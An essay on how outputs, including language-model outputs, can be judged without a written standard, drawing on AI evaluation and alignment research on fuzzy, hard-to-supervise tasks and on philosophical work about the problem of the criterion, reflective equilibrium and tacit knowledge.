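# Judging machine outputs when the standard cannot be written down

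## Judging an output when no answer key exists

An answer key is a list of correct answers, written before a test, that a marker checks each reply against. Arithmetic tests have one, but translations, summaries, essays and most advice do not. People now ask language models, which are programs that write text on request, for all of these, and somebody still has to decide whether the result is any good. Teachers, editors and examiners have faced this problem for much longer than computer scientists have, and much of the evidence on it comes from their work.

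Competent translators can judge a translation without an answer key. The French sentence *Elle n'a jamais su dire non* could become "She never learned to say no" or "She never could say no." Both are good English and give a reader the right idea. The first keeps some of the sense of the verb *savoir*, to know how, and so treats refusing as a skill she failed to pick up. The second is closer to everyday speech and sounds more like a remark about her temperament. The first is perhaps better for a novel about a strict upbringing, and the second for a subtitle, where space is short. Without any such context, two translators could disagree about which is better and neither would be wrong, but both would immediately reject "She never said that she knew."

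The *target* is the quality that an output ought to have, whether or not anyone can state it. Here, the output should be a good translation of that sentence. The *judge* is the person or model that decides how good the output is. The judge measures it against a *standard*, which may be written down or only in the judge's head. A *reference answer* is an output chosen in advance as correct or good, to compare other outputs with. If the reference answer were "She never learned to say no" and the judge only counted matching words, "She never could say no" would lose marks for a difference that may not be a fault. A *criterion* is one stated feature that counts for or against an output, such as keeping the tense of the original. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, usually with points or levels.

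Reference answers work well where experts can settle each case once and for all. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen gives the example of fraud detection. Analysts label each transaction in a set as fraudulent or not, and the evaluator compares a model's predictions with those labels. This saves the analysts from reviewing every prediction, but their mistakes affect the scoring, so a model that catches a fraud they missed is marked wrong.

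Criteria have a different weakness, because the same name can cover a lot of variation. Huyen compares three open-source tools (MLflow, Ragas and LlamaIndex) that all offer a criterion called faithfulness, meaning roughly that an answer sticks to the text supplied with the question. The tools give the judge different instructions and use different scales. One scale runs from 1 to 5, another has only 0 and 1, and the third is yes or no. A good faithfulness score therefore means little unless the team also reports the instructions and scale it used.

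*Reliability* is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same output agree. *Validity* is how far a judgement tracks the target it is supposed to measure. People can easily mistake reliability for validity because they can see agreement but often can't see the target. Huyen describes a 2023 experiment in which Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4, then a leading model, as a judge. Adding examples of evaluations to its instructions raised its consistency from 65 to 77.5 percent. They conceded that this need not mean higher accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake every time. Wu and Aji found a mistake of this sort in the same year. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early model from Anthropic, preferred answers of about 100 words with factual errors to correct answers of about 50. A judge that consistently favoured longer answers could be perfectly reliable, but it would be measuring length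 rather than its intended target.

### Why a target can be hard to put into words

Sometimes an answer key can't be written only because too many outputs are correct. Five neighbours might give a visitor five different sets of directions to the station, all of which work, and nobody could list every good set beforehand. Huyen notes that older systems mostly chose from fixed categories, so an evaluator could know the right choice in advance, whereas an open-ended request to a language model has more correct responses than anyone could collect.

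But the target in the station case is easy to state: the visitor gets there. There is no reference answer, but a judge can often do without one by looking at results. For example, there are endless ways to write a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but if it returns anything other than 5 for 15 and 20, it is wrong. Programmers test code like this all the time. One small problem in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises OpenAI created to test models, comes with seven such checks. Passing them does not quite prove a program correct, but it rules out many bad ones.

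A judge may also recognise quality without being able to say what it consists of. Most people know at once when a joke has fallen flat, but if asked why, they will say something about timing, which is probably true but would not help anyone tell a better joke. Such a judge has a *tacit standard*, one that they apply but cannot fully state (philosophers call the ability behind it tacit knowledge). Teachers mark essays even though it is hard to define a "good" one, which is Huyen's example of the difficulty.

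A different problem arises when the judge has not yet settled what they want. A couple looking for a flat tell the agent that they need a garden and a second bedroom. By the fourth viewing they have discovered that they care about morning light, which they had not mentioned, and that they care little about the garden. Careful questioning on the first day would not have revealed the preference for light, because they did not have it yet. This change in a judge's criteria, caused by judging outputs, is called *criteria drift*. Something close to it may be normal in skilled work. *Benchmarking real work*, a proposal for testing models on tasks from software engineers' own jobs, has the engineer write down only a broad intention before starting. The full specification and the conditions for judging a solution come after the engineer has finished the job. The main reason given for this order is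 that someone who has just done a piece of work can check another attempt at it quickly. But a specification written after the job can also include things the engineer found out only by doing it.

Some qualities are easy to state but hard for the judge to detect. A driver collecting a car after a brake repair knows that the brakes should work, today and next winter, but can't tell from a firm pedal and a reasonable bill whether the mechanic fitted the part properly. Huyen observes that most people can spot an error in a first grader's arithmetic, but few can do so in doctoral-level mathematics. Similarly, anyone can reject a book summary that is gibberish, but to find out whether a well-written one is accurate, the judge may have to read the book and perhaps know the subject too.

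These difficulties often occur together. In a comment on Ajeya Cotra's post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), a reader describes a business owner who asks a lawyer for a contract. The owner has a rough idea of what they want but cannot tell whether the clauses achieve it, while the lawyer understands the clauses but does not know what the owner wants. Many different contracts would work, so there is also no model contract to compare this one with. The remedy depends on which of these problems is responsible. Showing the owner several drafts might help them decide what they want, but it would not help them spot a clause that a court will not enforce.

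### Crisp and fuzzy tasks, easy and hard supervision

Researchers who study how to supervise AI systems use two distinctions to sort such cases. One, between crisp and fuzzy tasks, comes from Jan Leike, who works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on supervising AI at difficult work, Leike (2024) spoke of ambiguous, fuzzy tasks that might not have "one crisp, correct answer". The examples were questions for a judge: which of two replies is better, or less offensive; whether a statement is true; whether a person came to harm during a long run of actions by an AI agent. Leike treats each as having a true answer that is "out there somewhere" but usually unavailable. That seems right for the question about harm, but it is less obvious for the question of which reply is better, as the example of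 the two translators shows.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear evaluation criteria. People can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear evaluation criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about an output. The paper treats the two as ends of a spectrum, which is sensible because a task that looks crisp can involve many small decisions. It lists writing the code for an experiment as a crisp task, but also notes that the apparently crisp work of AI agents contains "many judgement calls about details".

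Their other distinction is between tasks that are easy and hard to supervise. A task is easy to supervise if people can tell good outputs from bad ones, and hard if human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise, and their example is deciding whether an image contains a bus. Any rule short enough to write down will include something that is not a bus or exclude something that is. "A long vehicle with many windows" also describes a tram, and it could exclude a bus half hidden behind a lorry, with only two windows showing. A rule that requires round wheels would exclude a child's drawing of a bus with square ones. Yet almost anyone can look at the picture and give the right answer in under a second.

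Being unable to define a good output is different from being unable to recognize one. Someone who can recognize a bus but can't define one will still judge buses soundly, though they will have trouble explaining a ruling or handing the job to a person who has never seen a bus. A driver whose brakes have been repaired is in the opposite position. They can say in a sentence what working brakes do but can't see whether the car has them, so a written definition would not improve their judgement.

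The bus example also shows that a task can meet one part of the definition of a fuzzy task without meeting the other. Bowkis and colleagues count identifying objects in images as fuzzy, and nobody has clear written criteria for a bus. But reasonable experts generally agree about buses, so this task is fuzzy only because it lacks written criteria. Experts do disagree in other examples, such as the two translations.

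In games, the result can be easy to judge even when individual moves are not. Cotra's post, published three years before Leike's talk, uses the phrase "fuzzy tasks" in a slightly different sense, for tasks where no simple program can generate an adequate training signal (the score from which a model learns). Giving health advice is fuzzy in this sense, but the board game Go is not, because its rules settle who has won. Cotra thinks that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from that signal alone, probably plays moves that the best human players could not reliably recognise as good. A judge can therefore supervise the program much better by counting wins than by assessing its moves. Huyen makes a similar point about chess, where the result of a game is easier to evaluate than the strength of a single move.

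The word "systematically" matters in the definition of hard supervision because a vote among judges will remove most of the damage from unrelated mistakes, but not from a blind spot they all share. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium through which they supposed light waves to travel, and physicists gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Their judgements were highly reliable, in the sense that they agreed with one another, but on this point they were not valid.

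How hard a task is to supervise also depends on who is judging and under what conditions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that are easy for an expert in the field to judge and hard for everyone else, because the expert can then say who was right. Limiting the judges' time also makes a task harder to supervise. In one experiment that Leike describes, people had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution to a grade-school maths problem was correct, because the task was too easy without a limit. Difficulty also varies within a broad category such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues class writing as fuzzy but easy to supervise, since people can judge it dependably, and they think this helps to explain why models already do it well. That is plausible for the style of a short letter, but much less so for Huyen's book summary, where accuracy matters most and is harder to judge than the prose.

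*Benchmarking real work* calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because the goal is clear but it is hard to check whether the output meets it. This definition suits someone assembling a test of AI models, since both kinds of task take a lot of work to grade and tend to be left out for that reason. But someone deciding whether to trust a verdict needs to know which kind of difficulty is involved, and the definition doesn't separate them.

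The cases that worry researchers most are both fuzzy and hard to supervise. In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay, Leike reports that a good part of a year's research at Anthropic had brought little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. The team did not really know why. Their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for do not benefit from reasoning, so methods built on reasoning did not help. Spotting a bus would be an extreme case, since thinking for longer rarely changes the answer. Leike also notes that people could still read and understand what the models of the time produced, and expects that many current methods will stop working in the same way once people cannot. A judge may not notice when that happens, because someone can feel sure that a fluent summary of a book is good without having read the book.

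## The circularity argument and the replies to it

Someone who cannot say what makes a translation good may still mark thirty of them in an afternoon. A sceptic can reply that this person is not really judging, because judging needs a standard and they do not have one. In steps, the argument runs:

1. To judge an output, a judge must apply a standard to it.
2. To apply a standard, a judge must be able to state it beforehand.
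3. For some targets, such as a good translation, nobody can state the standard.
4. So nobody can judge outputs against those targets.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks that translators can judge translations has to give up at least one of them.

A related puzzle goes back to Plato's *Meno*. Meno has made many speeches about virtue but cannot say what it is when Socrates questions him. Socrates says that he does not know either and suggests that they look into it together. Meno asks how Socrates will look for something when he knows nothing at all about what it is, and how he would recognize it if he found it. Socrates restates the challenge as a dilemma in which nobody can inquire either into what they know, because they already know it, or into what they do not know, because they do not know what to look for.

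The dilemma leaves out Meno's question about recognition, which is the one that matters to a judge. A judge already has the translation and needs to recognise whether it is good. People can recognise things they know only incompletely. A traveller who has forgotten the name of last year's hotel can still reject the wrong names and pick the right one when a friend reads out a list. Socrates answers Meno that the soul already has the knowledge and can recollect it. Few people now believe this, but it allows for knowledge that a person cannot yet put into words.

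Premise 1 is easy to grant if the standard may be tacit, but more doubtful if it means that a judge always consults a standard to check the output against. In *The Problem of the Criterion*, a lecture that first appeared in 1973, Roderick Chisholm (1982) holds that a person can know that this is a hand without applying any test or criterion. A judge may also be able to tell which of two outputs is better without having an ideal one in mind.

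Premise 3 is true only if "state" means "state completely". Any translator can state part of the standard (do not drop a negation, do not add facts), and may be able to state more of it after marking many translations, through criteria drift. But the sceptic's argument works only if "state" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. If a partial statement is enough, premise 3 is false of translation. If the statement must be complete, premise 2 sets a demanding requirement, and it is not clear that any judge has ever met it.

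Premise 2 also has everyday counterexamples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* reports one from Kevin McCain and William Rowley, who point out that a driver can comply with a 50 mph limit without knowing that it exists. The example is a little weak, because a driver whose van cannot reach 50 mph also complies, but she is not applying the limit. English speakers who wince at "a red big car" are a better example. Most of them could not state the rule for ordering adjectives, but they react when a phrase breaks it, even if they have never heard the phrase before.

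### Why a full rubric still needs judgement

Immanuel Kant gives a more general argument against premise 2 in *The Analytic of Principles*, part of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He separates understanding, the capacity to have rules, from judgement, the capacity to tell whether a particular case falls under a rule. Any general instructions for telling which cases fall under a rule would themselves be rules, so applying them would also take judgement, and adding more instructions would only repeat the problem. Kant concludes that judgement is a talent that "can be practised only, and cannot be taught".

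Kant's examples are a physician, a judge and a ruler, each of whom may know the rules of the profession well enough to teach them and still stumble in applying them. Such a person may lack natural talent for judgement, or may not have had enough training through examples and practice. So "cannot be taught" seems to mean that nobody can teach judgement by adding rules, since Kant thinks examples do sharpen it. But he also thinks examples rarely fit a rule exactly, and can get people used to following rules as formulas without grasping them in general.

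The same regress appears as soon as examiners try to make a rubric complete. Suppose a translation rubric awards points for keeping the original's level of formality, and the text is a teenager's message to her grandmother. One marker is unsure about "Hiya Gran", so the chief examiner adds a note that an informal greeting should stay informal. Another marker then asks whether "Dear Gran" is informal. The examiner can add a note about that too. Each note settles some cases but contains words that the markers have to apply to the next case.

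Ludwig Wittgenstein extended the argument in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) to a rule that seems to need no judgement at all. A teacher has taught a pupil to write out the even numbers and has checked his work below 1,000. Asked to continue past 1,000, the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The teacher protests that he was supposed to add two, and the pupil answers that he is going on in the same way. Nothing he wrote earlier proves that he understood the rule as the teacher did, and he could misread any further explanation just as he misread "add two". Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in how they go on to apply the rule. Kant calls judgement a talent, while Wittgenstein puts more weight on training and shared custom.

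A program can score translations by counting matching words, without anyone's judgement, but only because the machine carries out its instructions without needing further instructions for doing so. A sceptic who accepts this as a way out of the regress concedes that a rule can guide a result without a second rule to govern its use. Someone also has to decide that counting words is a sensible way to score the text, and the program does not settle that.

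If premise 2 were true, nobody could mark arithmetic from an answer key. The marker has to recognise a smudged figure on the page as the 7 on the key, and no key fully specifies what counts as a 7. The sceptic wanted to show that translation cannot be judged while arithmetic can, but this premise rules out judging either. Unstated judgement can still be less dependable for translation than for arithmetic. Hardly anyone will dispute the smudged 7, whereas two careful markers may disagree widely about whether a translation has the right tone. A rubric can be useful because it leaves them less to disagree about.

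### The stronger version and the wheel

A sceptic can grant all this and change the question. Perhaps judges do apply standards that they can't state, but why should anyone trust those standards? The stronger version of the argument is about justification:

1. A judge can justify a standard only by showing that it gives correct verdicts on particular outputs.
2. A judge can justify a verdict on a particular output only by appealing to a standard that they have already justified.
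3. So a judge can never justify either one, because each has to wait for the other.

Writing the standard down would not help here, since the sceptic can ask the same question about a published rubric.

This version comes from the ancient sceptics. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, lists five patterns of argument that lead a person to suspend judgement, and three of them together can be used against any proof. If someone offers a proof, the sceptic asks for a proof of that proof, and so on without end. If they stop at an assumption, the sceptic can assume the opposite. If they support the proof with the claim it was meant to prove, they are arguing in a circle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem of the criterion appears in the second book of the *Outlines*, in a dispute between sceptics and Stoics, and philosophers then largely lost interest in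 it until Michel de Montaigne revived it in the late 1500s. Montaigne wrote that we are "au rouet" (on the wheel), because we need an instrument to judge appearances, a demonstration to check the instrument, and an instrument to check the demonstration.

Chisholm explains the wheel with a pile of apples. Someone who knows how good apples look, feel and taste can easily sort them from bad ones. People would like to sort their beliefs in the same way, but they first need a method, and some methods are bad. If they say that science and common sense are good methods because they produce good beliefs, the sceptic asks how they know that the beliefs are good. If they reply that they can simply see which beliefs are good, the sceptic asks why they thought they needed a method.

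Chisholm identifies three responses. A "methodist" starts from a method and accepts whatever verdicts it gives. A "particularist" starts from cases that seem clear and works out a method from them. The sceptic says that neither is entitled to its starting point, and suspends judgement. An exam board behaves like a methodist if it fixes its marking scheme before seeing any scripts and never revises it. A translator is a particularist if they are certain that "She never said that she knew" is a wrong rendering of *Elle n'a jamais su dire non*, and then ask what is wrong with it.

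Chisholm objects that methodists choose a sweeping criterion without giving a reason, and may then reject good beliefs along with bad ones. His example is empiricism, the view that knowledge has to come from sense experience. David Hume applied it so strictly that hardly anything was left to know except one's own sensations. On a smaller scale, a marker who scores translations by their overlap with a single reference answer risks rejecting good translations along with bad ones.

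People who suspend judgement can still act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, the ancient sceptic still ate when hungry, followed local customs and practised a trade. On Michael Frede's reading of Sextus, an apprentice carpenter could make a table the way his teacher does without holding that this is the correct way to make one. Other scholars, among them Jonathan Barnes and Myles Burnyeat, think that Sextus gave up beliefs altogether. A sceptical examiner could presumably go on giving each essay the mark it seemed to her to deserve while declining to say that the marks were right, though this would probably not satisfy a student who had failed.

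Chisholm sides with the particularist, but admits that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question". He offers little support beyond the remark that we do know many things. The philosopher Robert Amico objected that this gives no independent reason to prefer particularism. The objection seems fair, since the remark is roughly what the particularist assumed at the start. Chisholm answered that particularism at least allows some progress towards an account of knowledge, and that the problem has no solution. He also thought the sceptic was no better off. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the sceptic assumes both that nobody can identify truths without a criterion, or a criterion without truths, and that questions which depend on each other in this way have no answers.

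For someone judging translations, the word "only" is a weaker point in the argument. Chisholm's wheel takes in all knowledge, so there is nothing outside it to appeal to, but a judge of translations can look up a word, ask the author what a sentence meant, or watch whether a customer can put up a shelf from the translated instructions. Chisholm himself quotes Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, on a traveller who doesn't suspect he is on the wrong road until it ends in a coal pit, when it takes "no great judgment" to see that he has gone wrong. The sceptic can ask why the judge trusts the dictionary or her own eyes, but that is a doubt about knowledge in general, and it applies just as much to someone marking sums.

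A judge cannot vouch for her own reliability. An editor might read twenty summaries, call eight of them good, reread those eight, find them good, and conclude that she is an excellent judge of summaries. If a source of belief can give knowledge before anyone knows that it is reliable, she seems able to establish her reliability this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* notes the common intuition that this makes knowledge too easy. But if she must know that she is reliable before trusting any of her verdicts, she is back in the circle, because she cannot use those verdicts to show that she is reliable.

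### Letting cases and principles correct each other

Another reply, from Nelson Goodman, accepts that standards and verdicts depend on each other but denies that this is fatal. Goodman was writing about rules of inference. *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (Stich and Nisbett, 1980) quotes the central passage. He held that we justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules, and justify the rules by showing that they fit the inferences we accept. He conceded that this looks circular but called the circle "a virtuous one". People amend a rule when it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applied the idea to moral philosophy and named the resulting state of agreement *reflective equilibrium*.

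A translation judge might revise in both directions within a week. She starts with the rule that a translation should keep the tense of the original. Then she reads a translation of a French history book that describes past events in the present tense, as French historians often do. The translator has rendered *En 1789, la foule prend la Bastille* as "In 1789 the crowd took the Bastille". This breaks her rule, but she is surer that "takes" would sound odd throughout the book than she is of the rule. Her new rule is that a translation should keep the time of the events but may change the tense where English normally uses a different one.

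A few days earlier she had accepted "There is no doubt that he missed his train" as a translation of *Il a sans doute raté son train*, because it read well and seemed close to the French. She has since concluded that a translation should not make a speaker sound more or less certain than in the original. That principle explains why she had rejected several other translations that changed "might" to "will". *Sans doute* looks like "without doubt", but in modern French it usually means "probably". The translation she accepted therefore makes the speaker sound too certain, and this time she keeps the principle and withdraws her approval.

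Her rules and her verdicts on cases both began with some credibility, and when they conflicted she gave up whichever she was less sure of. The stronger argument assumes that one side must be fully justified before it can support the other, and reflective equilibrium avoids the argument by dropping that requirement. But the method gives her no way to choose when she is equally sure of a rule and of a verdict that breaks it. Stich and Nisbett note that Goodman gave no guidance on such conflicts.

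Rawls admitted only "considered judgments", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as ones that people make when they are well enough informed, calm, and have nothing to gain from the answer. He also distinguished a narrow equilibrium, in which people look for principles that fit their initial judgments and make only small corrections, from a wide one, in which they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields. Ideally, the wide version would cover every plausible principle and every argument for it, but Rawls doubted that anyone could get that far.

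Some philosophers have wondered whether reflective equilibrium is definite enough to count as a method. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun answer with a formal model with two components: a person's commitments and a theory that tries to systematise them. They aim to show that the idea can be spelled out consistently, which is a weaker claim than that it leads people to the truth.

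### When bad judgements fit together

If a judge's starting verdicts are bad, bringing them into line with principles may only make them more consistent. Stich and Nisbett argue that this happens. Many gamblers believe that a number that has not come up for a long time is more likely to come up on the next turn, and they bet accordingly. In a fair game the chance is the same every time. Yet the gamblers' rule fits their bets, and they would probably endorse it if asked. Henry Coppée endorsed it in an 1874 logic textbook, telling readers that a face of the dice that has not appeared in very many throws becomes almost certain to appear. On Goodman's account, Coppée's rule and the bets that follow from it justify each other.

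In their medical example, 581 of 664 treated patients recovered, as did 287 of 328 untreated patients. Both rates are 87.5 percent, so the figures are no evidence that the treatment has any effect. In experiments with similar data, many people concluded that the treatment worked because so many treated patients had recovered. They were also willing to endorse the rule behind this conclusion, roughly that if B often follows A, then A makes B more likely. Stich and Nisbett admit that they have better evidence that people make bad inferences than that people endorse the bad rules on reflection, and that some of their cases rest on anecdote. But one stable set of bad judgements would be enough to show that fit alone does not justify a rule.

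A defender of Goodman can say that these people have not reflected enough. Stich and Nisbett agree that people can often be talked out of the gambler's fallacy by asking them how earlier throws could affect the next one. But Stich and Nisbett also told a few people who rejected the fallacy that a fair coin must give about equal heads and tails in the long run, so a run of heads has to be followed by extra tails. Some began to wonder, and Stich and Nisbett stopped, for moral reasons, before converting anyone. The argument is wrong because the totals can even out without extra tails. If a coin lands heads ten times in a row and the next 990 tosses split evenly, the total is 505 heads in 1,000, which is about half. More reflection would expose the mistake only if somebody brought up the right calculation, so where a person ends up may depend on who talks to them and when the discussion stops.

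A bolder defence is that the fallacy is justified for the gambler because he has no higher authority to appeal to. Stich and Nisbett find this bizarre and point out that he could ask a statistician. They therefore consider the proposal that a rule is justified when it fits the reflective practice of experts. That deals with the gambler, but it implies that anyone who knowingly disagrees with the experts contradicts themselves. Such people are sometimes right, as the first physicists to doubt the aether were. Stich and Nisbett settle on a looser account, in which calling a rule justified means that it fits the reflective practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. They accept that some disputes about whom to trust will then have no rational resolution. A publisher and a poet who disagree about who should judge a translation of a poem could be having such a dispute.

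Supporters of wide reflective equilibrium have a better answer than either of these, because their method can take findings about bias into account. A gambler who reads some probability theory, or a marker who learns that the order of the scripts affects her marks, has a reason to revise judgements that had seemed to fit together well. It is less clear how much this helps in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites a 2015 experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, in which the order and wording of cases swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Peter Singer has complained that a method which absorbs every criticism in this way is close to empty. T. M. Scanlon largely accepts the charge but thinks it matters little, because people using the method still may not declare any class of judgements justified, or leave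 any class out, before the process begins.

*What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a philosophy class, notes that the phrase can refer to a state of someone's beliefs, a method, or a theory of what justifies beliefs. Stich and Nisbett's cases count against the theory. A judge can still use the method to find conflicts among her own verdicts, as the translation judge did with the missed train, without assuming that resolving the conflicts makes a verdict right. Similarly, Scanlon says that one can accept that another person has searched conscientiously for equilibrium and still deny that the principles they reached are justified. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also presents reflective equilibrium as an account of justification rather than of truth.

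Stich (1988) later made the complaint more bluntly in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*. Many people care whether their ways of thinking lead to true beliefs, power over nature or happiness, but Stich saw little reason to care whether those ways of thinking meet the standards that happen to be built into our language. Most people who ask for a judgement of an output have similar priorities. A patient reading a translated leaflet wants the dose to be right, and is unlikely to care whether the translator's principles and verdicts agree.

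The regress of rules shows that every judge works to some extent without a stated standard. But neither Kant's regress nor Goodman's circle shows whether a given judge is right. The people who thought the treatment worked had a rule and a verdict that agreed perfectly. To find their mistake, they needed the recovery rate of the untreated patients, which they had but did not think was relevant.

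## Recognising quality without being able to define it

The idea of tacit knowledge owes most to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, points out that a cyclist can keep her balance even if she cannot explain how or believes a wrong explanation. Similarly, a person can recognise a friend at a glance, though any description they give of the friend's face will usually fit millions of other people. British police at the time had slides of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the picture was still only one clue among others.

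Polanyi argued that people grasp a whole by relying on its parts without attending to them. A batsman who watches his bat instead of the ball misses his stroke. If someone repeats the word "table" twenty times while concentrating on the movements of their lips and tongue, its meaning fades. Similarly, a judge who finds a translated sentence clumsy may be relying on its rhythm, word order and much else, but she is attending to the sentence as a whole, so she can't easily say which of these put her off.

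Researchers can sometimes identify the parts of a skill later. Polanyi accepts that motion studies pick out some of the movements in a skill, and that studying the features of a face separately can deepen a person's understanding of it if they then return to the face as a whole. But the skill came first, and a list of its parts is not enough to teach it. Like Kant's physician, medical students can know the textbook descriptions of symptoms and still be unable to use them until they have practised at the bedside under a teacher. Royce Sadler has said much the same about learning to mark student work.

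### Why no description makes a vase delicate

Polanyi's claim is about what a person can put into words, so a researcher might still one day write out the whole list. Sibley (1959) argues in *Aesthetic Concepts* that for some qualities no such list exists. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can see that a painting uses pale blues or that a play takes place in a single day. Seeing that a drawing is graceful, or a plot tightly knit, also takes some taste. The second kind of quality depends on the first, since a vase is delicate because of its particular curve and colour. But Sibley holds that no set of such features, however large, is enough to establish that a vase is delicate.

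He compares "delicate" with "intelligent", which has no strict definition either. Being good at chess and being able to weigh evidence count towards intelligence and never against it, and nobody could deny that a person with enough abilities like these is intelligent. But no number of typical features guarantees that something is delicate. Someone can hear that a vase is pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled, then see it and find it insipid. The features typical of delicate things are almost the same as those typical of insipid or washed-out ones, and a pale colour that makes one picture succeed can spoil another.

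Features can, however, rule out a quality. A painting that consists of one or two bars of very pale blue and grey on a fawn ground cannot be garish. Sibley also allows some exceptions, such as glassware, where thinner often means more delicate.

Sibley imagines a man with no eye for delicacy who studies what other people call delicate and works out rules from it. He would often say the right thing. But a slight change in an object could make his rules give the wrong answer, and if a friend invented reasons for calling a lumpish jug delicate, he could not tell that she was making them up. Sibley concludes that the man only guesses that things are delicate and never sees it. This seems right, but his guesses could still be good. A set of rules might predict a critic's verdicts fairly well without making any of them certain.

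### Skill, habit or prejudice

Sibley lists ways that critics get other people to see what they see, including pointing to a fleck of colour, offering a comparison, repeating themselves and sweeping an arm. If all of these fail, the critic may decide that the other person lacks sensitivity. A sceptic can reply that a snob with no standard would do the same. Suppose that a fiction editor turns down novels in the present tense because they feel thin to her. She may be noticing a weakness that such novels often have, or she may have spent her first years in publishing under someone who hated the present tense. She can't state her standard in either case, and the two would probably feel the same to her.

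The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had this kind of feeling while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After the interviews and field tests, he was convinced he knew how well each candidate would do. Results from the training school showed the assessments had almost no validity, but his conviction was as strong as before. He later called this the illusion of validity.

Gary Klein, who studies how experts make decisions at work, was more impressed by cases in which experts were right. Some nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests confirmed it, though at first they could not say how. Researchers went through particular incidents with them and identified a range of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical or nursing literature. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs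 of infection in adults.

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition, but mostly did not. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. First, the environment has to be regular enough to provide valid cues, which the expert need not be able to name. Second, the expert must have had a proper chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Feedback can also mislead. They retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. Because he did not wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease to them and his hunches came true.

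A chess player can meet both conditions. The rules stay the same, everything relevant is on the board, and every game ends in a result. Researchers have estimated that masters recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns and need about 10,000 hours to acquire their skill. When a master says a move looks wrong, it makes sense to listen even if she has not yet worked out why.

Stock picking does not meet the first condition. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price, so a stock picker can learn almost nothing from practice. The same person may be good at judging whether a company will do well commercially. Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are similarly skilled at some parts of their work and not others. This can lead to overconfidence, because people who are right about companies may assume that they are also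 right about share prices.

Literary editors, whom they do not discuss, are probably somewhere in between. An editor who cuts a paragraph can reread the page at once or ask a colleague, and she can make thousands of such cuts in a career. Her feedback on which novels will sell is much worse. Sales figures arrive long after the decision, luck affects them, and she rarely finds out how the manuscripts she rejected would have sold. A publisher may also spend more on promoting the books its editors believe in, which makes the editors look right, much as the physician's unwashed hands made him look right. If she is judging literary merit, most of her feedback is other people's opinions, and she may simply learn to share them.

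A judge of AI research gets a similar mixture of quick and slow feedback. Rerunning an experiment can show fairly soon whether its result holds up. It may take years to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing, and by then the models have changed and the cues the judge relied on may no longer work. If a paper argues that a safety method will still work on much more capable models, there may be no result to learn from yet. Kahneman and Klein cite a long study by Philip Tetlock in which experts made long-term political forecasts no more accurately than untrained newspaper readers. Predicting which research will prove worthwhile in the long run may be more like making those forecasts than like playing chess, though I know of no comparable study that settles it.

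People do not always learn, even when they have a good chance to. Baseball scouts watch a great many players and can follow their later careers, yet many gave too much weight to a player's looks. An employer can therefore use the two conditions to identify where skill is possible, but still needs to test each judge.

### What happens when judges give reasons

Asking a judge for reasons, an obvious way to test an unstated standard, can make the judgement worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with the experts than the others did. JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching guide to the experiment, describes the preferences of the students who gave no reasons as very similar to the experts'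 ratings. JoVE's repeat of the study measures agreement by having each participant rate five jams and calculating how closely their order matches the experts'.

In a second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. One group analysed their reasons and another evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons can draw people's attention to the wrong criteria, which they then use to choose. A student who likes a jam but can't say why might notice that it is lumpy and mark it down for that. Evaluating every attribute, they suggest, has a milder effect and makes the options seem more alike.

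This partly supports Polanyi, who thought that attending to the parts of a skill impairs it. But the batsman in his example fumbles a stroke he knows how to play, whereas the students seem to have replaced one standard with another.

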